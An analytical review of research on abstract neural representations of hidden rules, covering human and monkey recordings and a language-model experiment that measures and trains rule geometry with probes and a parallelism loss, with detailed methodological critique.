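The monkeys had finished training before the recordings began, so the results could not show whether the geometry appears together with the ability to infer. Hristos Courellis, Juri Minxha and their colleagues studied this question in people and published the study in *Nature* in 2024 (AZoLifeSciences, *Electrical Recordings Illuminate Neural Basis of Inferential Reasoning*, 2024). *A Study on the Content, Format, and Implementation of Neural Representations* (Courellis, 2025) describes the work in detail.

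The 17 participants were epilepsy patients whose doctors had implanted electrodes to monitor their seizures. Their task was almost identical to Zeng and Wang's text version, but it used pictures instead of nonsense words and gave rewards of 25 or 5 cents. Every session used four new pictures, so patients had to learn the answers afresh each time.

Patients completed 42 sessions, and Courellis excluded six in which they had not learned the answers. The other 36 sessions provided recordings from 2,694 neurons: 889 in the amygdala, 494 in the hippocampus, 1,042 in three areas of the frontal lobe, and 269 in the ventral temporal cortex, which responds strongly to what a picture shows.

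Courellis sorted the sessions by how patients answered the first new picture after their first error following a rule switch, where "new" means not yet shown under the new rule. Patients answered it correctly more often than chance in 22 sessions, but not in the other 14. By the end of each block, patients in both groups answered well, so the sorting separates patients who inferred the new rule from those who probably relearned each picture.

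Only the hippocampus showed a clear difference in how it encoded the rule between sessions with and without inference. Before the picture appeared, the rule was both decodable and abstract there in sessions with inference, but was neither in sessions without it. It was also the only task variable a classifier could read in that period. After the picture appeared, two variables were abstract in sessions with inference: the rule, and which of the two same-answer pairs the picture belonged to. Alternating blocks alone cannot explain the difference, because both groups of sessions had them.

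When the picture was held fixed, a classifier could distinguish the two rules with an average accuracy of 0.63 in sessions without inference and 0.67 in sessions with it, which is not a significant difference. Without inference, changing the rule shifted the responses to different pictures in unrelated directions, so a boundary learned from one picture did not transfer to another. With inference, these directions became more parallel, and both cross-condition generalization performance (CCGP) and the parallelism score (PS) rose.

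Single neurons showed the same change. For each picture-selective neuron, Courellis checked whether its response to each of the four pictures rose or fell when the rule changed. A score of 4 means that all four responses moved the same way, and 0 means that two rose and two fell. The average in the hippocampus was 1.8 without inference and 2.9 with it. The rule code was also spread over many cells. After Courellis excluded every neuron individually tuned to the rule or to the pictures, the remaining 412 of 494 neurons still represented the rule abstractly.

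Shattering dimensionality (SD), which reflects how many distinctions can be read from neural activity, rose along with abstraction in the hippocampus after the picture appeared. It was 0.57 in sessions without inference and 0.62 in sessions with it. This rise may have had more to do with how well patients knew the answers than with inference, because the patients who inferred the rule were also somewhat more accurate overall. When Courellis compared ten sessions of each kind with similar accuracy on ordinary trials, SD was 0.57 without inference and 0.58 with it, though the hippocampus still represented the rule abstractly in the sessions with inference.

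On error trials in the sessions with inference, the rule could no longer be decoded from the hippocampus, either before or after the picture appeared. The change was larger than in the monkeys, where ordinary decoding did not fall significantly. The ventral temporal cortex still encoded the picture on error trials, so the patients had apparently seen it. Simple inattention to the screen is therefore unlikely to explain the errors, but the patients may have lost track of the rule.

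Outside the hippocampus, the rule was abstract only in the dorsal anterior cingulate cortex. It was abstract there only before the picture appeared, and more weakly than in the hippocampus. In the monkeys, the rule was abstract in all three areas during that period. Courellis suggests that the rule code may form in the hippocampus and spread to the cortex with long training. Nobody has tested this within a single species, and the human recordings did not include the dorsolateral prefrontal cortex.

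### The effect of an explanation

After the first session, an experimenter told every patient that some pictures share a correct answer and that their answers usually change together, and advised them to watch for this. After a break of four minutes on average, a second session began with new pictures.

Five patients inferred the rule only after this explanation. In their hippocampus, the rule was not decodable in the first session, but it was decodable and abstract in the second. Four patients never inferred the rule, and it was not decodable in either session, so hearing the explanation was not enough to make the rule decodable. Three patients had already inferred the rule in the first session, and their PS for the rule was above chance in both sessions. Their CCGP was not, possibly because so few neurons were available.

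Courellis concludes that experience and instruction can lead to a similar geometry. That is a reasonable reading, but the experiment cannot separate the effect of the explanation from the effect of practice, because every patient heard the explanation and no group did a second session without it. The patients were also grouped by performance, so those who benefited from the explanation may have differed from the others to begin with.

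### Transfer that developed over weeks

Wójcik, Stroud and colleagues recorded from the lateral prefrontal cortex of two monkeys from the first day of a new task. The monkeys only had to keep looking at a screen, which showed a blue or green disc and then a square or a diamond. Blue followed by a square, or green followed by a diamond, led to a reward, and the other two combinations did not. As the monkeys learned, they looked away early more often on trials without a reward.

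Once the animals had learned this task, Wójcik and colleagues added a second pair of colours, pink and khaki. One took the role of blue and the other that of green. They call this role the context because it determines which shape leads to a reward. Unlike the rule in the other two studies, the context is visible on every trial, so this experiment examines how a code transfers to new stimuli rather than how subjects infer something hidden.

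Ordinary decoding of the context worked about equally well early and late in training with the new colours, but transfer between the two pairs of colours improved. Early on, a classifier trained on one pair performed only slightly above chance on the other. Neurons that distinguished blue from green showed no significant tendency to distinguish pink from khaki in the same way (the correlation between the two preferences was −0.15). By the last stage of training, the correlation was 0.37, and a classifier did about as well on the other pair as on the pair it was trained on.

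This result is hard to explain by the monkeys expecting a reward or preparing to look away, because Wójcik and colleagues measured it before the shape appeared, when the monkeys could not yet know whether the trial would be rewarded. The code for the combination of colour and shape, by contrast, transferred to the new colours almost immediately. That may be because the shapes were the same, but reward expectation could also more easily explain this code.

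In both experiments, shattering dimensionality (SD), the average decoding accuracy over all dichotomies, fell as the monkeys learned. In the first experiment, which had 35 dichotomies, the colour, the shape and the irrelevant width of the shape each became harder to decode, but the combination that predicted the reward did not.

This seems to conflict with the high SD in the monkeys that knew the hidden-rule task, and with Rigotti and colleagues' finding that dimensionality collapsed on errors. Wójcik and colleagues suggest that differences between the tasks may explain the conflict. Their monkeys saw one complete task from the first day, and its width feature never mattered. In tasks that switch between blocks, information that is useless now may soon be needed again, so there is a reason to keep it readable. This explanation is plausible, but a proper test would train animals on both kinds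 of task and compare the results.

### Limits of the evidence

All three studies compare geometry with behaviour without changing the geometry or the neurons that produce it. A monkey that has lost track of the rule might have a less abstract code and also make more mistakes, without one causing the other. Inference also doesn't strictly require an abstract code. Bernardi and colleagues note that an animal could store a large table of trial sequences, with entries such as "after an unexpected failure on image A, release the button for image B". Such a table would give the right answers without representing the rule.

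The tasks are also small. The hidden-rule tasks have eight conditions, and the subjects had seen all of them many times, including those left out of the classifier's training. Bernardi and colleagues propose a more direct test of whether the rule code supports generalization. A monkey that knows the task would learn a new visual cue for each rule, but see each cue with only three of that rule's four conditions. If the code does support generalization, the monkey should respond correctly the first time the cue appears with the fourth. They expect such experiments to be very difficult because each one needs many truly new situations.

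Another problem is that researchers pool neurons from many sessions, and often from several individuals, into artificial trials, so a pooled parallelism score (PS) doesn't show that any one brain has the geometry. Pooling roughly averages PS across individuals. If ten patients have equally strong rule signals, a pooled PS of 0.4 could mean that each has a PS of 0.4, or that five have 0.8 and five have 0.

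Pooling affects CCGP differently because independent noise averages out as neurons are added. If ten neurons give a transfer accuracy of 0.55, and each further group of ten carries an equally strong signal with independent noise, 490 neurons will reach 0.81. Neurons in a real brain share some noise, which can make the true accuracy lower or higher. Courellis argues that pooled and simultaneous recordings usually give the same decoding results, but acknowledges that shared noise can have complex effects on geometry.

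Wójcik and colleagues also pooled neurons across sessions in their learning study. They moved their electrodes before each session to find new cells, so they compared different samples of neurons at different stages of learning and could not track changes in individual neurons' preferences.

### Predictions for other systems

Despite these limits, the recordings suggest what to look for in any brain or artificial network that infers a hidden rule. The best-supported prediction is that, just before a new stimulus, CCGP and PS for the rule should be above their baselines if the system infers the rule. If the system instead relearns every pair separately, the rule may still be decodable, but a classifier should not transfer from one stimulus to another. Both hidden-rule studies support the first part of this prediction, and the sessions without inference support the second.

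The rule should be represented less abstractly before wrong answers than before right ones. During learning, transfer can improve while ordinary decoding accuracy stays the same, so measuring only decoding could miss the change. A verbal explanation that enables the system to infer the rule should produce much the same geometry as learning from feedback, but one that doesn't improve behaviour should leave the geometry unchanged.

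The recordings are a weaker guide to what happens once the stimulus is known. The rule stopped being abstract in the monkeys' dorsolateral prefrontal cortex at about that time, but it stayed abstract in the hippocampus of both species. Losing abstraction at one stage of processing is therefore compatible with inference. We also can't predict from these results whether SD should rise or fall with learning, since it did both.

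If a system reliably inferred the rule while its CCGP and PS for the rule stayed at baseline at every stage, that would be evidence against the idea that inference needs this geometry. The system might instead be using something like the table of trial sequences, or a rule code that a linear classifier cannot transfer.

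## A hidden-rule experiment in language models

In June 2026, Zeng and Wang gave the hidden-rule task to people and to language models. They sorted the sessions much as Courellis had sorted the patients', then compared the models' hidden states between sessions with and without inference.

### The sessions

The open models were four Llama models from Meta, with 1 to 70 billion weights, and seven Qwen 2.5 models from Alibaba, with 0.5 to 72 billion. Each completed 30 sessions, for a total of 330. All eleven are base models, trained to continue text but not to follow instructions. The prompt contains no instructions, only lines such as "baf left $25" and the current word.

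According to the paper's main text, these lines contain the model's own answers, but according to its methods section, they contain the correct answers and their rewards. If the methods section is right, no line contains $0, and after a wrong answer the model can read the right one in the new line. A person who presses the wrong button sees $0 and has to infer that the other button was right. With only two possible answers, the information is the same, but the model's evidence of a switch is a contradiction between lines rather than a missing reward.

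Zeng and Wang also ran 40 sessions with proprietary models such as OpenAI's GPT-5.1 and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. Outsiders cannot read the hidden states of such models, so these sessions provide only behavioural data. The human group consisted of 58 people recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small jobs, who did one session each.

The open models date from 2024 and the proprietary ones from 2025, so their success rates are a poor guide to what models can do in late 2026.

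### Which sessions show inference

Zeng and Wang first checked whether the model or person in each session had learned the answers at all. They measured accuracy on the last trial before each switch, when the old rule had been in force for at least 15 trials, and dropped the session if accuracy was not significantly above 50%.

The test for inference also uses one trial per switch. The error on the first word after a switch reveals that the rule has changed. The first inference trial is the next word that has not yet appeared under the new rule. A session counts as inference-present if accuracy on these trials across the session is significantly above 50%, and as inference-absent otherwise. In inference-present sessions, accuracy dropped to nearly 0% on the first trial after a switch, then recovered on the first inference trial to about 80% for the models and above 90% for people.

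A session has 10 to 16 blocks, so the test uses only 9 to 15 trials. With 12 switches, the model must answer at least 10 correctly to pass. A model that gets 80% of such trials right in the long run would pass only 56% of the time, so the inference-absent group probably includes sessions in which the model inferred to some extent.

The averages also suggest that the comparison is between more and less inference, not between inference and pure relearning. Over all their sessions, the open models answered 45% of first inference trials correctly. If the inference-present sessions averaged 80%, the rest must have averaged about 38%, whereas a learner that only stores pairs would score close to 0. Either some of the remaining sessions involve weak inference, or a contradiction makes the models unsure and they partly guess.

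Accuracy recovered slowly in the inference-absent sessions. *When Context Sticks* (2026) describes similar persistence when prompts switch from examples of a linear function to examples of a quadratic one. Error on the new function grew with the number of old examples and fell as new ones were added, though each additional one helped less. If the same holds for the hidden-rule task, recovery should be slower after long blocks than after short ones. This could be tested with the existing sessions, since block length varies from 15 to 32 trials.

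After exclusions, only 16.2% of the open models' sessions (about 53 of 328) were inference-present. The rate was generally higher for proprietary models and higher still for people. Among the open models, it rose with size, with a correlation of 0.83 between the percentage of inference-present sessions and the logarithm of the number of weights.

The selection of human sessions probably exaggerates the human lead. Zeng and Wang excluded the 17 people whose overall accuracy was below 80%, but did not apply this cutoff to the models. Someone who relearns every word separately makes four errors per block. With an average block of 23 or 24 trials, that limits accuracy to about 83%, and a few careless errors are enough to bring it below 80%. Someone who infers the rule makes one error per block and can reach 96%. The cutoff therefore removes mostly people who did not infer the rule. The proprietary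 models' rate is also uncertain because only 27 of the 40 sessions remained after exclusions.

### Scores for the rule

In their main analysis, Zeng and Wang concatenated the hidden states of all intermediate layers into one vector and scaled it to length 1. They did this separately for the position before the word and the one after it. No layer takes this combined vector as input, so a good score shows that the information is somewhere in these layers, but not that any one layer has all of it. They also analyzed the lower, middle and upper thirds of the layers separately.

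They then reduced the vectors to their principal components and sorted the correct trials into eight conditions by rule, answer and reward. Under a given rule, each word has its own combination of answer and reward, so the eight conditions correspond to the eight combinations of word and rule.

The table shows two versions of CCGP. One leaves out one condition on each side of the dichotomy, as described earlier. The other trains a classifier on two of the words under both rules and tests it on the other two. Each cell lists the average for inference-absent sessions, then the average for inference-present sessions.

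| Position and conditions left out | Decoding accuracy | CCGP | PS |
|---|---|---|---|
| After the word, one condition per side | 0.728 / 0.861 | 0.576 / 0.666 | 0.468 / 0.549 |
| After the word, two words | 0.788 / 0.862 | 0.754 / 0.850 | 0.407 / 0.495 |
| After the word, two words, upper third of layers | 0.843 / 0.922 | 0.814 / 0.916 | 0.451 / 0.534 |
| Before the word, one condition per side | 0.895 / 0.921 | 0.884 / 0.911 | 0.598 / 0.702 |
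| Before the word, two words | 0.755 / 0.794 | 0.762 / 0.818 | 0.367 / 0.446 |

### The rule code after the word

Once the word was in the prompt, CCGP for the rule was 0.090 higher in inference-present sessions than in inference-absent ones, and PS was 0.081 higher. Both differences remained significant after correction for testing all 35 dichotomies. In inference-present sessions, the answer was also easier to decode, but its coding directions were less parallel, and CCGP and PS for the reward were lower. The dichotomy between the two pairs of words that share an answer was easy to decode in both groups.

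Zeng and Wang conclude that inference is associated with a more abstract geometry, not just with a general increase in what a linear classifier can read. The increase is specific to the rule, but decoding accuracy for the rule rose by 0.133, more than CCGP did. The inference-present sessions contain more readable information about the rule, but it is less clear that its format is different.

Leaving out two words gives a cleaner measure of transfer than leaving out one condition per side. With one condition left out per side, most splits confound the word with the rule, so a strong word code lowers CCGP. This confound should be severe here because word identity was nearly perfectly decodable in both groups, with an accuracy and a CCGP of about 0.99. Training on two words under both rules removes the confound, and CCGP for the rule rises to 0.754 in inference-absent sessions and 0.850 in inference-present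 sessions.

These scores differ from ordinary decoding accuracy by only 0.034 without inference and 0.012 with it. Nearly everything a linear classifier can learn about the rule from two of the words therefore carries over to the other two, even in sessions where the model fails the inference test.

The planned answer, which the hidden state should contain at this position, cannot explain the CCGP of 0.850 for the rule. It can only lower the score or leave it unchanged, because the relation between answer and rule depends on the word. The answer to baf is left under rule 1 and right under rule 2, and for zir it is the reverse. A classifier that learns from baf and teq that left means rule 1 would therefore get every trial with zir and dru wrong. One trained on baf and zir cannot use the answer at all, because left occurs equally often under both rules.

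But it may help explain why CCGP, in the version that leaves out one condition per side, is lower after the word than before it. When Zeng and Wang removed the directions that encode word, answer and reward from the hidden states after the word, CCGP and PS for the rule partly recovered. Removing the same number of random directions did not have this effect. The rule code seems to persist after the word but to become mixed with the information needed for the answer, much as Bernardi and colleagues suspected happens in the monkeys' prefrontal cortex.

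The two groups differed most in the upper third of the layers. With one condition per side left out, CCGP there was 0.155 higher in the group with inference, decoding accuracy was 0.180 higher, and PS was 0.064 higher. In the middle third, decoding accuracy was about 0.71 in both groups.

In the lower third it rose from 0.346 to 0.449. Zeng and Wang count this as a significant increase, but both values are below chance, so it doesn't show a gain in readable information. A layer that encodes only the word would also score below chance under cross-validation. If the baf trials in the test part happen to come mostly from rule 1, the baf trials left for training come mostly from rule 2, and the classifier learns the wrong label. With 15 trials per condition and random assignment to the five parts, the expected accuracy of such a layer is about 0.37. The lower layers in the inference-absent sessions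 therefore look much like layers that encode only the word. This problem does not affect the result for the upper layers, where accuracy is far above chance.

### The rule code before the word

Before the word appeared, decoding accuracy and CCGP for the rule were both close to 0.90, even in inference-absent sessions. CCGP as Zeng and Wang compute it here cannot test the prediction from the brain recordings that a system relearning every pair separately should have no transferable rule code at this point, so the high values only appear to contradict it.

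The reason is the choice of labels. For this period, Bernardi and colleagues used the labels of the previous trial, which the monkey had already experienced. Zeng and Wang evidently use the labels of the current trial, since decoding accuracy for word identity is close to chance at this position. The task picks each word at random, so before the word appears, the states labelled baf-1 and teq-1 are random samples of the same rule-1 states. A classifier trained without baf-1 is still trained on the same kind of state from the other rule-1 trials, so CCGP is ordinary decoding accuracy with a slightly different number of training trials.

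The results fit this account. With one condition per side left out, CCGP is within about 0.01 of decoding accuracy in both groups. With two words left out, it is higher than decoding accuracy, at 0.818 against 0.794 in inference-present sessions. CCGP can train on all the trials of two words, while ordinary decoding has to set a fifth of them aside for testing, so the higher CCGP makes sense if the left-out words aren't really new to the classifier, but would be odd if they were.

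PS has the same problem. Before the word, all four coding directions are estimates of one and the same vector, which runs from the mean state under one rule to the mean state under the other. With enough trials they would be perfectly parallel. What keeps PS below 1 is the noise in the condition means. If trials are roughly independent,

PS ≈ D² / (D² + 2V/K)

where D is the distance between the two rules' mean states, V is the total variance of single trials around their own rule's mean, and K is the number of trials per condition. Zeng and Wang use K = 15. A PS of 0.60 then corresponds to V = 5D², and a PS of 0.70 to V = 3.2D². With V = 5D² and 30 trials per condition, PS would be 0.75 instead of 0.60, although nothing about the model had changed.

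Zeng and Wang call this rise in PS, from 0.598 to 0.702, the clearest effect of inference before the word, and interpret it as a more consistent coding direction. A larger separation between the rules, relative to the scatter of the trials, explains the rise more simply. The small rise in decoding accuracy also supports the finding that the rules are further apart in inference-present sessions, but the evidence does not support the claim that the geometry at this stage is more abstract. Sorting the same hidden states by the previous trial, as in the monkey study, would properly test that claim.

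The objection to CCGP no longer applies after the word, because the word has changed the model's state and the left-out conditions really are different. Noise still affects PS, though, and may account for part of the 0.081.

### What the recent text gives away

The rule is hidden because no line names it, but a reader who knows both sets of answers can infer it from any finished line. For example, "baf left $25" can only come from rule 1. The models can attend to this line directly, and Zeng and Wang found that their attention was concentrated on the most recent trials. A classifier could therefore decode the rule from a hidden state that contains only the last few word-answer pairs, even if the model has no general representation of the rule.

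Even when words are left out, a classifier could also succeed by recognizing blocks, because the trials in a block share most of their recent text. An average session has about 13 blocks. If the block means are in general position in 12 or more dimensions, a flat boundary can separate the rule-1 blocks from the rule-2 blocks even if their positions are unrelated to the rule.

Both possibilities weaken the conclusions one can draw from the high scores in inference-absent sessions (0.88 before the word and 0.75 after it). A model may have a general rule code in those sessions and fail to use it, or it may have no such code. The differences between the two groups of sessions are more robust, because both groups have the same text format and block structure. Still, a model that brings more of the recent text into its hidden state could both infer better and score higher.

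Zeng and Wang measured how much the concentration of attention changed around a switch. The change was larger in inference-present sessions, and sessions with a larger change also had a higher CCGP (rank correlation up to 0.40) and PS (up to 0.44) for the rule. These results could mean that attention to the right lines builds an abstract rule code, or just that the hidden state contains more of those lines.

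The most informative moment is right after the first line that contradicts the old rule, before any other word has appeared. A classifier trained on other blocks could show which side of the boundary the hidden state is on then. The state should already have crossed if the model infers the rule, but should cross gradually as more words are corrected if it relearns pairs. Zeng and Wang pool the correct trials of whole blocks, so their scores provide little information about this moment.

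### Comparison with the human hippocampus

Zeng and Wang describe the upper layers as a "hippocampal-like functional band". After the stimulus, the models do resemble the patients. In both, sessions with inference show better transfer of a rule classifier from one stimulus to another and more parallel coding directions.

The patients and the models differ before the stimulus appears. *The shape of our thoughts* reports that a representation of the rule in the hippocampus distinguished patients who inferred the rule from those who did not. The models seem to represent the rule before the word in both kinds of session, since a classifier can decode it. Zeng and Wang acknowledge this difference and suggest that it arises because the earlier trials remain in the prompt. This is plausible, since patients have to remember those trials.

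The change after the stimulus in the models also differs in kind from the one in Courellis. When Courellis held the picture fixed, the rule was decodable about equally well with and without inference, but the two cases differed in whether the code for one picture worked for another. In the models, decoding accuracy and CCGP both rise, by 0.074 and 0.096 in the version that leaves out two words. This looks more like a stronger rule signal than a reorganization of an existing one.

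The models also differ from the hippocampus in how they represent pairs of stimuli that share an answer. In the hippocampus, the dichotomy between the two pairs of pictures was abstract in sessions with inference, while in the models the dichotomy between word pairs was already strong without inference. The comparison therefore supports only the conclusion that, in both systems, a rule code that transfers well between stimuli tends to accompany inference, which is a narrower claim than the name "hippocampal-like" suggests.

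### The effect of model size

The inference-present sessions come disproportionately from large models. If large models also have a stronger rule code in all their sessions, the two groups will differ even if the geometry is unrelated to whether a given session shows inference.

A hypothetical example shows how large this effect could be. Suppose CCGP is 0.70 in every session of the large models and 0.56 in every session of the small ones. If large models account for 80% of the inference-present sessions and 30% of the inference-absent ones, the group averages are 0.67 and 0.60. This difference of 0.07 is not far from the observed 0.090, even though no model's CCGP varies between its sessions.

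Zeng and Wang's permutation test does not address this, because it shuffles the labels "present" and "absent" across the sessions of all models and so treats over 300 sessions as independent when they come from only eleven sets of weights. Two of their control analyses, which remove strongly tuned features and equalize the lengths of the vectors, don't address it either.

It is hard to tell from the reported correlations how much model size matters. Decoding accuracy for the rule after the word rose significantly with size. CCGP and PS also tended to rise, with rank correlations of 0.49 and 0.40, but neither correlation was significant. With eleven models, a rank correlation has to exceed about 0.6 to reach significance, so these results do not rule out a considerable effect of size.

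The results support the claim that models which infer more often tend to have a stronger rule code, but they don't yet establish that the same model has a different geometry when it infers. Comparing sessions of the same model would settle this, and the data already exist for models that show inference in some of their 30 sessions but not in others.

### Repeated trials and errors

If a condition has fewer than 15 correct trials, Zeng and Wang draw from them with replacement. Copies of the same trial may then end up in both the training and the test data for ordinary decoding, which inflates its accuracy. This should be rare in the main analysis, because an average session has about 38 trials per condition, including errors. The inflation would be greater in inference-absent sessions, which have fewer correct trials, so it would tend to make the reported difference in decoding accuracy look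 smaller.

This problem doesn't affect CCGP, because all copies of a trial belong to the same condition and stay on the same side of the split. It can affect PS, because a condition mean based on fewer distinct trials is noisier, and noise lowers PS. Any repeated draws could therefore make the inference-absent sessions look less parallel than they are.

Repeated draws matter more for the analysis of errors. In inference-present sessions, CCGP and PS for the rule were lower on error trials than on correct ones, and the drop was largest for PS. This matches the prediction from the recordings. But errors are scarce in these sessions, so if Zeng and Wang also drew 15 trials per condition here, many must have been copies, which alone would lower PS.

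The timing of the errors also makes the error result weak evidence about whether a degraded rule code leads to mistakes. In an inference-present session, the model gets almost every first trial after a switch wrong. The prompt contains no evidence of the new rule yet, so the hidden state should still reflect the old one, but the trial is labeled with the new one. A classifier that reads the model's current belief perfectly would be marked wrong on every such trial. Bernardi and colleagues avoided this problem in their main analyses by using only trials at least five after a switch, while Zeng and Wang describe no such exclusion.

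As of early December 2026, nobody seems to have published a replication of the experiment or a reply to it. *Emergent Structured Representations Support* (2026), which appeared four months earlier, reports evidence that language models build structured latent representations from the prompt and use them for inference. That makes the general idea more plausible but does not test the link between CCGP, PS and inference. Zeng and Wang study that link further by training models in ways that change their geometry.

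## Does changing the geometry change the inference?

Zeng and Wang ran two training experiments to test whether the geometry contributes to inference or merely accompanies it. In one, they trained models on the task and checked whether the geometry changed. In the other, they trained the geometry and checked whether inference became more common. Both experiments used LoRA, which freezes a model's weights and trains small matrices added to them.

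### Training on the task

In the first experiment, the models read whole sessions as text and learned to predict the answer and the reward on each line. The loss, the quantity that training reduces, excluded the words, which are random, and the first line after each switch, which no learner could predict. It covered the rest of each block, including the first appearances of the other three words. With about 12 switches per session, training directly rewarded the models for inferring the new rule on about 36 lines. Training, validation and testing used separate pools of nonsense words, so the models could not succeed by memorizing them.

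| Average over sessions | Base models | After training on the task |
|---|---|---|
| Inference-present sessions | 16.2% | 76.1% |
| Accuracy on the first inference trial | 0.45 | 0.77 |
| Decoding accuracy for the rule | 0.750 | 0.869 |
| CCGP for the rule | 0.591 | 0.666 |
| PS for the rule | 0.481 | 0.638 |

The geometry changed mostly in the middle and upper layers. Some change was expected because more sessions were inference-present. If sessions with and without inference had kept their average scores from the base models, and only their proportions had changed, CCGP would have averaged 0.64 and PS 0.53. The actual CCGP is only slightly higher, but PS is much higher. Training therefore made the coding directions more parallel than the increase in inference alone would predict, perhaps partly by reducing the scatter of single trials, which also raises PS.

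This experiment shows that learning the task changes both inference and geometry. It can't show that one change caused the other, because training might have improved both through a third change, such as teaching the attention layers to attend to the latest line that contradicts earlier ones.

### A loss that makes coding directions parallel

The second experiment gave the models no reward for predicting text. Its only loss, which Zeng and Wang call GeoStruct, penalized coding directions that were not parallel. Let m(r, a, w) be the mean hidden state over trials with rule r, correct answer a and reward w. For each of the four combinations of answer and reward, there is one coding direction for the rule:

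d(a, w) = m(1, a, w) − m(2, a, w)

These four directions form six pairs. Up to constant factors, the loss is

L_rule = average of (1 − cos θ) over the six pairs

L = L_rule + L_answer + L_reward

where θ is the angle between the two directions in a pair. The other two terms use the coding directions for the answer and the reward in the same way.

Suppose a training batch is one session of about 300 trials. The model reads the session, and the training program takes the hidden state at each trial's word. The program sorts these states into the eight conditions by the true rule, answer and reward, and averages the roughly 38 states in each. It uses the eight means to compute 12 coding directions, four per variable, and 18 cosines. It then adjusts the LoRA matrices to raise the cosines.

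Every word's correct answer flips with the rule, so two conditions with different rules but the same answer always have different words. Suppose baf and zir earn $25 under both rules, and teq and dru earn $5. Among the $25 conditions, the rule direction for "left" then runs from zir-2 to baf-1, and the one for "right" runs from baf-2 to zir-1. In a layer that encodes only the word, these two directions are exactly opposite.

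The table gives the loss for three simple codes, assuming little noise and words that are equally far apart. The last column shows how well a rule classifier trained on two words does on the other two, averaged over the six ways to choose the training words.

| What the layer encodes | L | Transfer to the other two words |
|---|---|---|
| The word only | 3.33 | 0.50 |
| The word, plus the same rule shift for every word, as long as the distance between two words | 2.67 | 1.00 |
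| Rule, answer and reward, each in its own direction and equally strong | 0 | 0.83 |

The loss heavily penalizes the second code, even though that code best fits the idea of an abstract rule. The third code has no penalty, but transfer is at chance when the two training words share an answer, because the classifier cannot separate the rule direction from the answer direction. The loss therefore favours a layer that already encodes the correct answer over one that represents the word and the rule independently.

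### Results of the parallelism loss

The share of inference-present sessions rose from 16.2% to 43.2%, and accuracy on the first inference trial rose from 0.45 to 0.63, even though the loss does not evaluate the model's output. Zeng and Wang also applied the loss to one part of the network at a time.

| Layers the loss was applied to | Gain in accuracy on the first inference trial | Geometry of the rule after training |
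|---|---|---|
| Lower third | +0.048 | Lower layers: CCGP from 0.29 to 0.36, PS from 0.14 to 0.28. Middle and upper layers: no systematic change (CCGP 0.56–0.60, PS 0.36–0.56) |
| Middle third | +0.166 | Middle and upper layers: CCGP 0.66–0.67, PS 0.67–0.78 |
| Upper third | +0.206 | Upper layers: PS about 0.87 |
| All | +0.178 | Increases mainly in middle and upper layers |

The gain from the lower layers was not significant after correction for four comparisons. The other three gains were significant, with p-values close to the smallest possible with eleven models, so nearly all the models must have improved. The confidence intervals for these three gains overlap widely, so there is no good evidence that the upper layers are a better target than the middle ones.

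The weak result for the lower layers suggests that the benefit of training with this loss depends on which layers are trained. But it doesn't show that parallelism causes the improvement in the higher layers. The lower layers may not yet have enough information from earlier lines to identify the rule. If so, they couldn't learn either the rule or a parallel code for it from this loss.

PS also poorly predicts how much inference improves. Training on the task produced far more inference-present sessions than the parallelism loss did (76.1% versus 43.2%), even though its PS of 0.638 was lower than the values the loss produced in the upper layers. This PS comparison is rough because the 0.638 figure combines all intermediate layers. Still, a highly parallel code is evidently not enough for reliable inference.

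### What else the loss teaches

Zeng and Wang interpret the two experiments together as evidence that abstract geometry is functionally involved in reasoning. But the parallelism loss needs the true rule, answer and reward of every trial. These labels give the model a lot of information about the task, although Zeng and Wang present the method as needing no additional annotations.

The model learns from the labels which rule is in force. It can reduce the loss by moving its states under the two rules further apart, so that noise in the mean of each condition matters less. This rewards the model for tracking the rule, even right after a switch, when the labels already follow the new rule.

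The answer term may be a bigger problem. It rewards a direction that separates "left" trials from "right" trials under both rules, which requires the hidden state to contain the correct answer. The base model already turns its hidden state into a preference for "left" or "right". If training strengthens the signal it uses to do this, answers can improve without the model using a parallel rule code.

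Several controls could distinguish these explanations. The simplest is to train with L_rule alone and see how much of the gain remains. A second would teach the rule without requiring parallelism, by training a separate linear readout of the rule for each word, so that each readout could use a different direction. If inference improved as much as with the original loss, parallelism would not be the reason.

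A third control would keep the loss but change how the conditions are grouped. There are 840 distinct ways to place the eight conditions at the corners of a cube, and only one matches rule, answer and reward. With any of the other 839, the loss would require just as much parallelism, but mostly for dichotomies irrelevant to the task. If such a grouping improved inference as much as the true one, the gain could not depend on making the rule's coding directions parallel.

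Randomly shuffling the labels of single trials would be a weaker control, as a study of a much smaller network shows. In *Structure-Specific Representational Priors Causally Control the Grokking Delay*, Howe (2026) trained a one-layer transformer to add two numbers modulo 97, with an extra loss that pulled together the hidden states of examples in the same group. When the groups were based on the correct sum, 22 of 30 runs generalized to new examples, compared with none of 20 for random groups of the same sizes.

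The random grouping blocked learning in this comparison, but the network doesn't need the correct grouping to generalize. All ten runs without any extra loss generalized, and so did 14 of 15 runs when Howe grouped the examples by the difference of the two numbers, which is the wrong answer to the task. Subtraction requires the same periodic features of the numbers as addition, whereas a network can only memorize random groups. Only the correct grouping produced large speedups, though not in every run.

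The extra loss increased the overall size of the weights two- to threefold, so Howe also checked whether it acted through that increase. In 15 runs without the loss, Howe imposed the same changes in weight size, and none of the runs generalized. Zeng and Wang do not describe a control of this kind or a version of their loss with other groupings.

### Readable information that a model doesn't use

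A model's answers may not depend on its rule code, even if that code is readable and parallel. Two 2026 studies measured how often this happens in language models, one in arithmetic and the other in geometry.

Kumar, Prasad and colleagues (2026), in *Linear Probes to Bayesian Manifolds*, examined addition and multiplication of numbers up to 99 in three models with 6 to 8 billion weights. They read the hidden state at the equals sign, just before the answer, and looked for 108 concepts, such as the carry or the last digit of the result. For each concept they asked four questions:

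- Can a linear probe find it?
- Do its values form a recognizable shape, such as a helix?
- Does the shape belong to this concept or come from a related one?
- Does the answer change when the shape is removed?

Without preprocessing, 89% of the 1,620 combinations of model, task, layer and concept were decodable. To test whether a shape belonged to its concept, Kumar and colleagues removed the directions of related concepts and checked whether the evidence for the shape grew. The evidence grew in only 19% of the 1,330 cases they could test, some of which used preprocessing. Removing all the directions found by the probe lowered the models' accuracy by 12.6 percentage points on average, and removing only those occupied by the shape lowered it by 7.7. Just 46 of the 1,330 cases passed all four tests.

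That last number probably makes the gap look larger than it is. The last digit of a product depends only on the product of the factors' last digits, so its shape must come from a related concept, even if the model computes with that shape. Shapes belonging to their own concept affected the answer no more often than the others (41% of cases against 42%), which is a more useful result.

The rule in the hidden-rule task has a similar problem, because the word and answer together determine it. Zeng and Wang removed the word, answer and reward directions, which is similar to the third test. CCGP and PS partly recovered, which suggests that the rule has its own code. But Zeng and Wang removed the directions only in the data they analyzed, not in a running model, so the result doesn't show whether the answers depend on that code.

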